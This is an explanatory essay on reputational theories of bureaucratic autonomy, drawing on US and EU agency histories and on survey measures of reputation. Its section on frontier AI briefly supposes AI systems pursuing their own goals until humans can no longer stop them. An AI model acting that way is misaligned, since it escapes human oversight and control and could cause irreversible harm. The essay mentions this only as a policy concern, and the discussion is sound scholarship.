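# Reputational theories of bureaucratic autonomy and an agency's choice of jurisdiction

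## How agencies gain, refuse and lose tasks

Reputational theories of bureaucratic autonomy hold that a public agency's power rests largely on whether legislators, regulated firms, experts and the public think it does useful work and does it well. Officials know this and try to protect their agency's reputation. The theories use this to explain how agencies behave, including which tasks they claim and which they leave alone. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Moshe Maor developed the best-known versions.

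An agency is a unit of the executive branch with its own staff and legally defined tasks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Some agencies are part of a department, as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is part of the Department of Justice. Others, such as the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, operate more independently of the president. An agency's jurisdiction is the set of matters on which it may lawfully act. Officials tend to call it "turf". *Friend or Foe?*, Busuioc's study of how European police and border agencies cooperate, uses that word for an agency's distinctive jurisdiction or mission.

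An agency has some choice about which of its legal powers to use. Staff and money run short, statutes leave room for judgment, and the agency can leave a power unused without consequences, at least for a while.

### How a task reaches an agency

Agencies usually get their tasks from statutes. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act to curb abusive lending to people borrowing against homes they already owned, and it gave the Federal Reserve the power to write further rules. According to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024), the Fed could choose whether to widen the definition of a high-cost loan. Congress also directed it to prohibit loans that the Fed regarded as unfair, deceptive or designed to evade the act. This prohibition was a duty, but the Fed itself judged which loans met those conditions.

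A president can also assign a task by order. In June 2018, President Trump signed Space Policy Directive 3 in response to growing satellite traffic. The directive made the Department of Commerce the civilian point of contact for tracking objects in space and managing space traffic, according to the department's *Space Policy Directive 3 Brings Space Traffic Coordination to Commerce*. An order is quicker than a statute but weaker. It moves work between officials who already answer to the president, but Congress still decides whether to pay for that work, and the same president or a later one can change the assignment.

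Congress can also transfer a task from one agency to another without consulting the agency that loses it. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and moved to it the Fed's rule-writing power under the 1994 act, along with consumer protection powers from other federal regulators.

Finally, an agency can find a new task in a law it already enforces. Legislators write in general terms, such as "drugs" or "unfair practices", and eventually someone invents a product they didn't have in mind. Officials then have to decide whether the law covers it. An agency makes a jurisdictional claim when it publicly declares that the law does. A court may later reject the claim, but the agency doesn't need permission to make it, so its own wishes matter more here than when it gains tasks in other ways.

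### How an agency stays out of a task

The same discretion also lets agencies refuse a task, give up one they have, or hold a power and hardly use it.

The standard example of an agency refusing a task is the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, its director until 1972, who would not take on drug enforcement. The political scientist James Q. Wilson tells the story in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989). According to a reader's review on Goodreads, Wilson wrote that Hoover worried drug work might corrupt the agents or blur the bureau's focus. This is weak, second-hand evidence of Hoover's motives. The bureau's reluctance seems to have outlasted him, though. *Getting Down to Details*, a review Reason published when the book was new, lists among the book's findings that the FBI was a reluctant participant in the drug war.

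An agency can refuse a task only as long as its superiors allow it. The FBI had no choice about taking part in drug enforcement after January 1982, when Attorney General William French Smith gave it jurisdiction over drug offenses alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and made the head of the DEA report to the director of the FBI. Justice Department officials had considered merging the two agencies. According to the DEA's anniversary history (2026), the change raised the number of agents available for federal drug enforcement from 1,900 to almost 10,000.

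An agency usually needs a willing successor to give up a task, as the military found with satellite collision warnings. US Strategic Command, which then ran the country's space-tracking network, used to send these warnings to satellite operators. Its head, General John Hyten, told a hearing that the command had reluctantly taken on the job after an Iridium communications satellite hit a defunct Russian one in 2009. The command had to pull about 100 people off other missions, The Space Review reported, and Hyten looked forward to moving the dozens still doing the work into roles closer to warfighting. Stephen Kitay, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for space policy, welcomed the 2018 directive giving the work to the Commerce Department for the same reason in the Space.com article *Defense Department Turning Over Space Traffic Control to Commerce, But Details Unclear*.

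Carrying out the handover has taken much longer than ordering it. Commerce had to build its own warning system, and when it was nearly ready, the second Trump administration tried to cancel it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*. The system survived and had over 70 satellite owners on board, but more than eight years after the directive, an uncertain budget still kept it in the pilot stage, as Jewett (2026) reports in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*.

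The Fed kept its authority over mortgage lending but barely used it. The 1994 act covered only the most expensive loans, those with very high fees or an annual rate more than 10 percentage points above comparable Treasury debt, and most lenders stayed below those limits. In December 2001 the Fed lowered the rate threshold to 8 points, the lowest the statute allowed, and began counting the premiums for a much-criticized type of credit insurance as part of a loan's cost. Lenders largely abandoned the insurance, but the new threshold had much less effect. In 2005, at the peak, the act covered about 36,000 loans, less than half of one percent of that year's refinancing and home improvement loans, while subprime loans made up about a fifth of new mortgage lending. The Fed did not write a rule broad enough to cover the whole subprime market until July 2008, when that market had already shrunk significantly.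 The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis accused the Fed of a "hands-off approach".

Federal Reserve History gives several reasons why Fed officials did not tighten the rules on subprime lending. Many of the big subprime lenders were not banks, and no regulator examined them regularly, so a rule might have gone unenforced. Tighter rules might also have cut off credit to people who had always struggled to get it. And officials expected predatory lenders to find a way around any list of forbidden practices. These could be sincere judgments about policy, or they could reflect a fear of being blamed for a rule that visibly failed. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, which makes it difficult to attribute an agency's inaction to concern for its reputation.

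### The puzzle of the unwanted task

If agencies simply wanted more money and power, none of this should happen very often. An agency would take whatever it could get.

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, gave the classic statement of the budget-maximizing view, in which officials try to make their bureau's total budget as large as possible, provided it covers the cost of what the bureau produces. In Niskanen's example, the value that the public places on one more unit of output starts at 200 and falls by 1 with each unit, while the cost per unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, the point at which value and cost are equal. A bureau sells its whole output for a single all-or-nothing budget, so it can ask for the full value of everything it makes, which is 200Q − Q²/2 for output Q. It grows until this sum only just covers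 its total cost, 75Q + 0.25Q², at about 167 units, two-thirds more than the industry would produce.

Niskanen's model is about how much of one thing an agency does. Extending it to new tasks depends on his explicit assumption that the things officials may care about, such as salary, power, public reputation and how easy the bureau is to manage, all rise with the budget. If they do, an agency will always welcome a task that comes with money. Hoover, if the summary of his view is right, worried that drug work would bring the FBI more agents and money but damage its reputation.

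In a 1978 study of the FBI and the DEA, quoted in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*, Wilson wrote that "it is the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets", that mainly drives public executives. By autonomy he meant acting independently of the groups with authority to constrain the agency. An agency earned it by building enough goodwill and prestige to deter attacks.

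Wilson's later account was looser. *Bureaucracy* describes a state registry that issued drivers' licenses and could plausibly have argued for becoming a one-stop office where people also paid their taxes and parking fines, but seemed content to provide one service. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), Wilson's former student John DiIulio quotes a passage that attributes officials' choices to several factors at once, including the need to manage workload, colleagues' expectations and the officials' own convictions.

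The three cases of avoidance differ in how well they distinguish between these views. Collision warnings took resources from Strategic Command's other missions and brought it no large gain in funding, so even a budget-maximizer might have wanted to give them up. The Fed funds itself from its own earnings and had little money to gain from writing mortgage rules. The FBI's long refusal is the case that counts against Niskanen, because a federal drug mission would very likely have come with agents and appropriations. Autonomy explains the refusal better, but the explanation is loose until someone can predict which tasks will reduce an agency's independence and which will increase it.

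Carpenter wrote a 2001 history of US agencies around the turn of the twentieth century. As Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* summarizes it, bureau chiefs were able to create the parcel post and the agricultural extension service, often despite an indifferent or hostile Congress, because farmers, academics and businesses trusted their agencies to be effective and public-spirited. Maor has applied the same idea to how an agency decides whether to claim authority over something new. People often reduce the two accounts to the rule that agencies take on tasks that strengthen their reputation for competence and avoid tasks that would make them look weak.

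The rule is useful but will need correcting, because Strategic Command and the FBI were both reluctant to take on tasks that they were good at or could soon have been good at. Strategic Command ran the network of radars and telescopes that tracked satellites, but it still wanted to hand the job of issuing warnings to a department that had to start building a system. The Justice Department brought the FBI into drug cases partly for its skill in investigating money laundering and organized crime.

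An agency's skill at a task can also matter less than who else performs it. Busuioc compares two European Union bodies that depend on help from national authorities: Europol, which supports police work, and Frontex, which supports border control. National police forces were very reluctant to cooperate with Europol, while border authorities worked with Frontex fairly smoothly. Busuioc argues that both kinds of authority were protecting a reputation for doing something that no one else did. Working with Frontex helped border authorities do their job without threatening that reputation, but police forces risked turning Europol into a rival if they cooperated with it.

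### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Among other catastrophes, people fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or disable essential infrastructure, or that AI systems could pursue their own goals and humans could no longer stop them. These catastrophes differ in scale from the everyday harms of software because they would involve very large numbers of deaths or a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

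Reputational theories start from what people already believe about an agency, but no agency has a record of preventing this kind of disaster. Several know something about a related problem, such as weapons or computer security. It is unclear whether that knowledge makes them competent at this task, and even their own staff may not know. Everyone would notice a failure, but success would be hard to show because outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency had prevented a disaster or the danger had never existed.

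That description implies that most agencies should be reluctant to take on new tasks. Busuioc expects them to be especially wary of work outside their core role when it is also complex or publicly visible, since complexity makes competence hard to demonstrate. Yet Wilson also observed that agencies seek tasks that no one else performs. An agency can gain such a task by being the first to claim responsibility for a danger that no agency clearly owns.

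## Bureaucratic autonomy and how agencies earn it

Wilson's view that goodwill and prestige protect an agency's autonomy does not explain how an agency with neither could acquire them. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, addresses this question by comparing three US departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to launch national policies they had largely devised themselves. The Department of the Interior did not, although it had seemed better equipped to do so than any other agency of the time.

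### What counts as autonomy

By Carpenter's short definition, an agency has autonomy when its officials do what they want and politicians and organized interests defer to them, even though those politicians and interests would prefer a different action or none. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, quotes a longer definition from the book's first chapter. This one requires "sustained patterns of action" by an agency whose aims differ from those of other political actors. It also requires that no elected authority, organized interest or court will check or reverse those patterns. The definitions differ slightly, because only the short one requires that someone would have preferred the agency to act otherwise. An agency might therefore meet the long definition when nobody objects to what it does, provided that its aims are its own.

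Autonomy in this sense is more than discretion, the leeway a legislature leaves when it writes a law. Carpenter, as quoted by Caughey and colleagues, calls discretion "only a bare tendril of autonomy". The Fed had discretion over high-cost mortgages, but Congress set the limits of that discretion and could have narrowed them. An autonomous agency can influence the limits themselves, including which laws Congress passes and what those laws contain.

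Many political scientists use "autonomy" and "discretion" interchangeably. Bersch and Fukuyama (2023), in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as the degree of discretion that an agency's political superiors should grant it. Under this definition, politicians grant autonomy, and it makes little sense to ask how an agency earns it.

Legal independence is also different from autonomy. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate railroads and the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to police unfair competition. Carpenter argues that both took orders from whichever coalition dominated Congress, although they were independent commissions meant to rely on experts and stay free of party control. In 1913 Congress told the ICC to work out what the railroads owned and owed. The job doubled the commission's size, and politicians expected it to take ten years,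 but even crude estimates of the railroads' assets did not appear until 1933. In a 1920 act, Congress told the ICC to plan the merger of the railroads into larger systems. The commission took nine years to adopt a plan, and every year from 1926 to 1928 it asked Congress to take the job away.

Unlike the FBI with drug work, the ICC wanted to give up a task at which it was visibly failing. Although the agency was independent, it had to ask permission to do so.

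### From a small trial to a new law

Caughey and colleagues list three conditions that Carpenter considers necessary for autonomy. The first is political differentiation, meaning that officials have aims of their own, not simply adopted from a party, a president or an industry. The second is distinctive capacity, meaning staff and an organization that can devise and carry out new programs. The third is legitimacy, meaning that a wide range of citizens and politicians believe the agency has this capacity and are willing to back its programs.

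An agency's legitimacy depends on what it has a reputation for and on who believes in it. Carpenter calls the belief that an agency provides something no other body can "reputational uniqueness". Politicians have little reason to defer to an agency if they have a good alternative to it. The agency's supporters also need to come from groups that otherwise have little in common, so that no single party or interest can direct the agency in return for its support.

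The Interior Department's pension program shows the danger of relying on one set of supporters. An act of 1879 let the department distribute billions of dollars to Civil War veterans, and the money reached people in every state and class. But the department's organized support came from Republicans in Congress and the Grand Army of the Republic, the veterans' association, and it did what they wanted. When it proposed centralizing the pension system, nobody took up the idea.

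Agencies that gained more autonomy usually began with recruitment. Carpenter argues that civil service reform, which replaced party appointments with exams and promotion on merit, was not enough, because presidents still chose the top officials and industries could still influence those choices. Hiring through a bureau's own professional networks mattered more, because it filled some bureaus with people who shared a view of the bureau's purpose.

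These officials then ran a small trial with the money and powers they already had. A small trial needs little approval and does limited damage if it fails. If it worked, they publicized it. Those who benefited came to rely on the program and asked for more of it, and officials who already knew scientists, editors, farm leaders and reformers through their work could bring these groups together to support a larger version. By the time the request for a new law reached Congress, a member who voted no risked offending several kinds of constituents. Congress gave way, and the agency could repeat the process with a larger program and more supporters. Carpenter credits middle-level officials with most of this work.

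One can easily read such a story into any program that survived, since every surviving program has supporters. Caughey and colleagues worry that Carpenter's definition mixes up autonomy with the conditions that help to produce it. If a good reputation is part of what autonomy means, nobody can test whether reputation causes it. They also repeat an older warning that an agency that always does what Congress wants can look identical from outside to one that Congress cannot control, because Congress never punishes either. The informative cases are therefore those in which officials and politicians openly wanted different things.

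### Agriculture gains the forests

At the start of the twentieth century, the Interior Department's General Land Office ran the federal forest reserves, while the government's trained foresters worked for the Department of Agriculture under Gifford Pinchot. Pinchot had wanted the reserves since taking charge of forestry there in 1898. In June 1902 the House voted 100 to 73 against transferring them to Agriculture. Joseph Cannon of Illinois, soon to be Speaker, was a leading opponent and once called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud".

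Pinchot responded by publicizing the bureau's work and asking friends in science and the professions to vouch for it. Much of the press came to accept that nobody else in the country knew as much about forestry. According to Carpenter, the transfer's backers included the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade, along with members of the House Public Lands Committee who had earlier applauded Cannon. Congress approved the transfer on February 1, 1905. Pinchot's bureau, which became the Forest Service that year, gained 63 million acres, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Gifford Pinchot*.

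The transfer is weaker evidence of autonomy than it appears, because Interior did little to resist it. A Department of Agriculture circular records that Interior's officials considered the technical problems of forestry outside their province, asked Agriculture's experts for advice and soon recommended the transfer themselves. Agriculture gained the reserves, so its circular may overstate how friendly the handover was. But by then a land-fraud scandal in Oregon had also discredited the General Land Office, which gave Congress a reason to move the reserves regardless of its opinion of Pinchot. Like the Commerce Department with satellite warnings, Pinchot was taking over work that the previous agency was at least partly willing to give up.

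Pinchot's next move is better evidence. The Forest Service began charging logging, mining and ranching businesses to use the forests, although the 1905 act made no provision for such fees. Western Republicans were furious. One senator wondered how Pinchot had acquired a "right to legislate", and another politician complained about a publicity operation that mailed more than 9 million circulars a year. In 1907 Congress took away the president's power to create new reserves in six western states, and in 1910 President Taft dismissed Pinchot, so Carpenter goes too far when he writes that Congress could do little but watch. Still, for several years the Forest Service collected fees that powerful members of Congress opposed.

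A second bureau in the same department had a similar success in 1906, when Congress passed a national law against adulterated food and medicines. Harvey Wiley, head of the Bureau of Chemistry, had campaigned for such a law for twenty years, and Republican Congresses had repeatedly voted it down. Wiley lectured around the country, sent Congress his bureau's data and built a coalition of more than a hundred organizations, from the American Medical Association to the Women's Christian Temperance Union. He and his colleagues then wrote much of the act, which later gave rise to the FDA. According to Carpenter, the same coalition defended the bureau whenever opponents tried to restrict it.

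### Interior loses its freedom to spend

The Interior Department's Reclamation Service gained autonomy before it had a reputation. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave the department more than $100 million to spend at its own discretion on developing dry land in the West. Few agencies have started with so much money and so little supervision. About ten years later, Carpenter writes, the service had squandered its funds, and Congress put all its projects under outside review and took tight control of its budget. The service had wide discretion under the statute, but no coalition that would punish Congress for taking it away.

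The case fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Congress might have restricted any bureau that wasted $100 million, however good its reputation had been. Carpenter argues that strong reputations rested on real ability, so reputation and performance mostly rise and fall together in these histories. Separating their effects would require an agency that performed well but had a poor reputation, or the reverse.

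### The Post Office enters new businesses

The Post Office began with a bad reputation that was largely deserved. It lost millions of dollars a year in the 1880s and held more jobs for party loyalists than all other federal departments combined, according to the Richmond Fed. *Strengthening State Capacity* compares more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905, as civil service reform reached their post offices at different times. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs and handled more mail per worker, so the department's later reputation had some basis in better performance. But Congress enacted the reform, so politicians helped build the capacity that Carpenter credits with freeing officials from their control.

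In the early 1890s Congress resisted new postal services, citing the Post Office Department's deficit. As the deficit shrank, the department won three large programs. Rural free delivery brought mail to farm residents, who had previously had to collect it from a post office. Postal savings, which Congress approved in 1910, let people deposit money at almost any post office that sold money orders. Officials had argued for it by citing the banking panic of 1907 and immigrants' distrust of private banks. They joined farm groups, journalists and welfare reformers to defeat bankers' attempts to limit the department's powers. Parcel post followed in 1912. Congress gave the postmaster general unprecedented authority to set package prices, and by 1913 the department was taking a good deal of business from private carriers.

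The department could also refuse demands from elected politicians. Laws of 1873 and 1890 had given it power to keep pornography and lottery material out of the mail, and enforcing them earned it a reputation as a moral guardian, whereas the Forest Service had a reputation for expertise. After 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn the department's power to exclude mail against their political opponents, but Carpenter reports that postal officials refused. This is one of the clearest signs of autonomy in the book, because the officials defied a president and their overseers in Congress on a matter that both cared about.

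### Who wanted rural delivery?

Carpenter's *State Building through Reputation Building* (2000) argues that postal officials did more than anyone else to conceive the rural delivery program and get it through Congress. The political scientist Samuel Kernell replied in 2001 that Congress had been in charge throughout.

Most of the events that led to rural free delivery are undisputed. John Wanamaker, a Philadelphia department store owner who had raised money for the Republicans' 1888 campaign, became postmaster general in 1889 and tried free delivery in villages. The trials went well, but Congress refused to pay for a much larger program. In 1893 Representative Thomas Watson of Georgia secured $10,000 for a trial among farmers. The next postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, refused to run it, saying he needed at least $20 million. That figure later turned out to be guesswork, according to NALC's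 *Rural delivery*, a history from the letter carriers' union. Congress doubled the money to $20,000 and asked for a plan, but Bissell balked again. Congress doubled the money once more, and under Bissell's successor, William Wilson, the first five routes opened in West Virginia on October 1, 1896.

Kernell points out that for about three years Congress kept trying to give money to a department whose head did not want it. Farm groups and populist politicians had taken up the idea without prompting from Wanamaker, who himself called Congress "the real boss of the department". Kernell thinks elections explain the stops and starts better than the department's standing does. Democrats took the House in 1890 and did not want to help a prominent Republican with a pet project. After the 1896 election Republicans held the presidency and both houses, and the money began to flow. Congress then left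 the details to postal officials because they all wanted the same thing. Kernell calls this delegation, and it required no special deference to the department.

The best evidence for this view is how the routes were distributed among congressional districts. Kernell and Michael McDonald had estimated how many routes districts received from 1895 to 1898, depending on who held the seat. A Republican who had just taken the seat from a Democrat by a very narrow margin could expect about 17 routes if he was running again and about 9 if he was not. A Democrat who had narrowly taken a seat from a Republican could expect about 2. Officials who cared only about cost or the number of likely readers are unlikely to have produced this pattern. Kernell also cites a letter in which an Indiana congressman warned August Machen, the official who ran rural delivery, that a late start to one route would lose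 him hundreds of votes.

Other decisions can support either side. Machen's office required farmers who wanted a route to petition their representative. Carpenter regards this as a clever way to send Congress a large number of demands for the program. Kernell notes that members of Congress could take credit for every new route and blame the Post Office for every refusal. In 1901 the department began closing small post offices as rural routes replaced them, and many local postmasters lost their political jobs. Carpenter thinks officials forced Congress to give up patronage, while Kernell suspects that members were happy to let someone else do the firing. Nobody has found a record that settles who first proposed either rule.

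In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter replies partly by disputing the order of events. Wanamaker first asked for trial money without naming a sum, and the House gave him the $10,000. He asked for $6 million only after the village trials suggested that the service could pay for itself, and Congress refused. Bissell then concluded that a program on such a small budget was a waste of time. Carpenter also disputes that farmers' petitions arrived in a steady stream. Wanamaker prompted them in 1891, their number rose and fell over the decade, and it surged only after Machen and a colleague made petitions a condition of getting a route in 1898.

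These corrections show that postal officials created some of the demand that Congress later responded to. They do less to explain Bissell's conduct. He may well have thought the sum too small, but an agency intent on building its reputation through small trials should have welcomed money for one. Carpenter also accepts in his reply that party interest affected the program's growth. Appropriations leveled off between 1908 and 1912 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted, then rose again when Democrats felt it was their turn.

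Members of Congress had good reason to care about rural mail delivery. *Delivering the Vote (2016)* finds that it moved representatives' positions toward those of their rural constituents on issues such as temperance and immigration, though only in counties with newspapers. This could be seen as a deep kind of autonomy, in which an agency's program changes what politicians want, but there is no sign that postal officials intended it.

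On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Carpenter's. Postal officials promoted rural delivery, tested it and designed much of the system, but Congress decided when to pay for it and strongly influenced who got it first. Rural delivery is therefore a poor example of officials prevailing over politicians. The forest fees and the refusal to pursue Roosevelt's opponents are better examples.

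Bissell headed a department with a large deficit and a weak reputation, yet he ignored Congress's wishes on rural delivery and got away with it until he left office. This suggests that an agency needs very little support to put off a new task, though it may need a strong coalition to win one.

### Politicians still assign most tasks

Kernell's objection applies well beyond the postal service. Congress writes the statutes and controls the money, so it may seem odd to explain an agency's tasks by what the agency wants. Carpenter replies by citing David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's study of laws that gave powers to agencies between 1947 and 1992, which found that the powers went to existing agencies in 79 percent of cases. Those agencies had staff, allies and opinions before Congress started drafting, and they could try to influence what it wrote.

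The figure shows that agencies had the opportunity, but not that they used it successfully. Congress may choose an existing agency because it expects that agency to obey. Caughey and colleagues describe research predicting that politicians will usually delegate more to agencies whose aims are close to their own. An agency that wins a task this way has pleased its superiors, so the short definition of autonomy would not cover it.

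Reputation probably matters least when Congress has already decided what it wants and is choosing an agency to do it. It matters more when legislators are undecided or need an agency's expertise to design the program, as they did with forestry and food. An agency has the most freedom when it reinterprets an old law or leaves a power unused, because politicians then have to agree among themselves before they can overrule it.

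Carpenter's theory began as an account of the Progressive Era, but the political scientist Patrick Roberts has since applied it to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Carpenter has also loosened the theory, conceding in later work with George Krause that autonomy and reputation need not go together. The Reclamation Service, for example, had years of autonomy without a reputation to justify it. Politicians may also think highly of an agency and still give it detailed instructions and a tight budget.

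## Organizational reputation and how it is measured

Researchers can test whether reputation gives an agency autonomy only if they can observe the two separately. This is rarely possible in Carpenter's histories, because the letters, hearings and newspapers that show what people thought of an agency often come from the same fights that the agency won. Surveys and text analysis now measure reputation more directly, though they don't capture every aspect of it that matters in the theory.

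### What the definition covers

In *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, Carpenter defines reputation as "symbolic beliefs about an organization" embedded in a network of audiences. These beliefs concern the organization's abilities, intentions, history and purpose. Maor writes in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* (2016) that scholars in the field agree on this definition.

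The beliefs are symbolic in that a single episode can stand for the whole agency. Few Americans have read a drug review, but many came to see the FDA as their protector after it kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market. Audiences form a network because they take cues from one another, as Pinchot understood when he asked scientists to vouch for his bureau. Some audiences matter more than others. A low opinion among the legislators who set an agency's budget usually harms it more than one among people who never deal with it.

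Reputational uniqueness adds a comparison with other agencies. Maor likens it to what the sociologist Philip Selznick called "distinctive competence" in 1957. An agency can stand out for its expertise or efficiency, or for protecting people in a way no other agency does. An agency that does good work is still not unique if another could take over without anyone noticing much difference.

Reputation differs from performance because audiences see only part of what an agency does, and some tasks attract criticism however well an agency carries them out. In *How does organizational task matter for the reputation of public agencies?*, Verhoest, Boon and colleagues (2021) examined ten years of media coverage of 40 agencies in Denmark and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They tested whether agencies that serve people directly, such as garbage collectors, attract more criticism because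 everyone can see their failures and knows whom to blame, or whether regulators attract more because they stop people from doing what they want. The coverage fit the second prediction better, and this held for every kind of criticism the researchers distinguished. Unless regulators are also worse at their jobs, their reputations suffer because of the task itself.

Legitimacy, unlike reputation, is the belief that an agency has the right to make its decisions. A good reputation can help an agency gain legitimacy, but people can accept an agency's authority and still have a low opinion of the agency. Lee and Van Ryzin's *Bureaucratic reputation in the eyes of citizens* analyzes a 2013 survey in which 1,500 Americans rated the Internal Revenue Service well below NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of the people who gave it low ratings presumably still accept that an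 agency has to collect taxes.

### Why one signal of quality is not enough

Economists often model reputation as a belief about a single hidden quality. Suppose people think an agency is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good agency makes a serious error in 10 percent of its decisions and a bad one in 40 percent. After one error, the probability that the agency is good falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.2. Everyone who started with the same belief and saw the same error should reach the same probability.

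Carpenter and George Krause reject this reading in their 2012 article *Reputation and Public Administration*. A public agency has several goals, so it has no single quality for people to estimate. Its audiences also interpret its actions differently because they want different things. When the FDA turns down a drug, a safety researcher may see sound caution, while a patient who hoped to take the drug sees an error. An economist could add more qualities and audiences to the model, with each audience updating its own beliefs. This would account for the agency's several goals but not for the differences in interpretation, because an audience has to decide what counts as an error before it can update its beliefs.

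Audiences also tend to see an agency as more unified than it is. Its divisions may disagree about a decision for months, but outsiders see a single announcement. According to Maor, what people know about an agency may parallel what they know about its head, especially if the head is famous. Maor also draws on psychological research showing that people who feel good about something tend to judge its benefits as high and its risks as low. Someone who likes an agency may therefore assume that it is honest and skilled without knowing much about either quality.

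### Four dimensions that can conflict

Carpenter divides reputation into four dimensions. Performative reputation is the belief that an agency gets its job done, which includes being able to make others comply. The Post Office could rely on this reputation when it sought new services, because people could see whether the mail arrived.

Technical reputation is the belief that an agency has the skill its work demands, regardless of its results. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies heavily on it. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) describes how critics attacked EFSA's assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. EFSA's director accused them of trying to discredit the scientific process, and later said that it was politicians' job to represent the public's values and EFSA's to advise on science.

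Moral reputation is the belief that an agency is honest and protects those it serves, as many Americans believe of the FDA. Carpenter also includes compassion for people harmed by the agency's decisions in this dimension. Procedural reputation is the belief that an agency follows accepted rules. The European Chemicals Agency tried to strengthen its procedural reputation during the glyphosate dispute. Rimkutė quotes an official who said the agency had published unusually detailed explanations and tried to make sure everybody was heard properly.

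Raising one of these reputations can lower another. Hearing everyone out takes time, and firms waiting for a decision may conclude that the agency can't get things done. A medicines regulator that asks for another trial may impress scientists but look heartless to patients who have no other treatment. A large fine shows strength, but if it closes a factory, the workers may wonder whom the agency is protecting. Publishing data for the sake of openness can also cause trouble if companies expected the agency to keep it confidential.

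These conflicts give officials a reason to choose which reputation to emphasize. Rimkutė reports that EU agencies mostly stress technical skill and performance, though they have broadened their appeals over time. *Building organizational reputation in the European regulatory state* tracks these appeals by counting keywords for each dimension in the agencies' own communications. The counts show how an agency wants to appear, which may differ from how its audiences see it.

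### Is the theory circular?

A historian can reason in a circle even when the definition of autonomy leaves out reputation. If the historian concludes that an agency had a good reputation because Congress gave it wide discretion, but would have concluded that its reputation was weak had Congress restricted it, then no event could count against the theory.

Carpenter's cases are less open to this objection. Pinchot's bureau had admirers before it gained control of the forests, and the Reclamation Service had autonomy without a reputation. But Carpenter knew the outcome of each case when he chose which letters and editorials to quote, and the archives contain both praise and criticism of most agencies. The objection therefore weakens the evidence more than the theory. A fair test requires measuring reputation without looking at how much autonomy the agency has, preferably before that changes.

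For a long time, nobody measured an agency's reputation itself. Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020), in *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, quote Maor's complaint that scholars of bureaucratic reputation measured only threats to it in the media. Verhoest and colleagues' count of media criticism is an example of this older approach.

### Asking the audiences

Lee and Van Ryzin (2019) created a survey scale in *Measuring bureaucratic reputation*. According to their 2017 conference paper, they started with thirty statements about an agency's performance, morality, procedures, technical competence and likability, refined them with help from twenty academics, and then surveyed more than 300 US citizens. Answers to the different kinds of statement were so similar that Lee and Van Ryzin combined them into a single score. People who gave an agency a higher score were also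 more likely to support its autonomy, budget and power.

The scale seems to work outside the United States. Andreeva and Willems (2025), in *The bureaucratic reputation scale*, tested it in New Zealand, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands by asking people about their national banks. The statements worked the same way in all four countries, so researchers can compare scores between them.

A single score fits the idea that people see agencies as unified, but it fits poorly with a theory that has four dimensions. Overman and colleagues suspected that citizens knew too little about agencies to tell the dimensions apart, so they surveyed people with a stake in ECHA's work. At their request, the agency identified about 2,100 such people and invited them. In two rounds in 2017, 361 and 347 people completed the survey, about a third of those invited each time.

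The researchers used factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. In the first round they found three groups, which matched performative, moral and procedural reputation. Technical reputation did not form its own group. The researchers think this is because a chemicals regulator can hardly perform well without expertise, and they suggest repeating the survey with an agency that does more routine work, such as a tax office.

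The second round separated the three dimensions less clearly. Correlations between them ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 would mean that they were indistinguishable. The researchers cut the survey to seven questions, which lowered the highest correlation to 0.87, still above the usual limit of 0.85 for treating two dimensions as separate. Among the 203 respondents who dealt with ECHA at least once a year, it was 0.83. Overman and colleagues conclude that people need direct contact with an agency to judge the dimensions independently. A difference of 0.04 is weak evidence for that, particularly as the researchers had already removed questions that related to more than one dimension.

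*Measuring the multidimensional reputation of a medicines regulatory agency* (Son, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. In 2024, 1,000 members of the South Korean public rated the country's medicines regulator. Most had probably never dealt with it directly, yet their answers also fell into three groups: technical competence, on which the regulator scored 74 out of 100, performance (71) and procedure (70). Neither survey found all four of Carpenter's dimensions, because technical reputation was not separate in the earlier results and moral reputation was not separate in these.

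The high correlations also suggest that gains on one dimension do not usually come at the expense of another. People who rated an agency well for performance mostly did not rate it poorly for morality or procedure. The dimensions may still conflict in particular decisions or between audiences, but a survey of general impressions would miss such conflicts.

Survey results also depend on who responds. More than half of the respondents in each round of the ECHA survey worked in manufacturing, and no more than seven worked for nongovernmental organizations. The survey therefore mainly reflects the views of regulated companies, and environmental campaigners might have rated ECHA quite differently.

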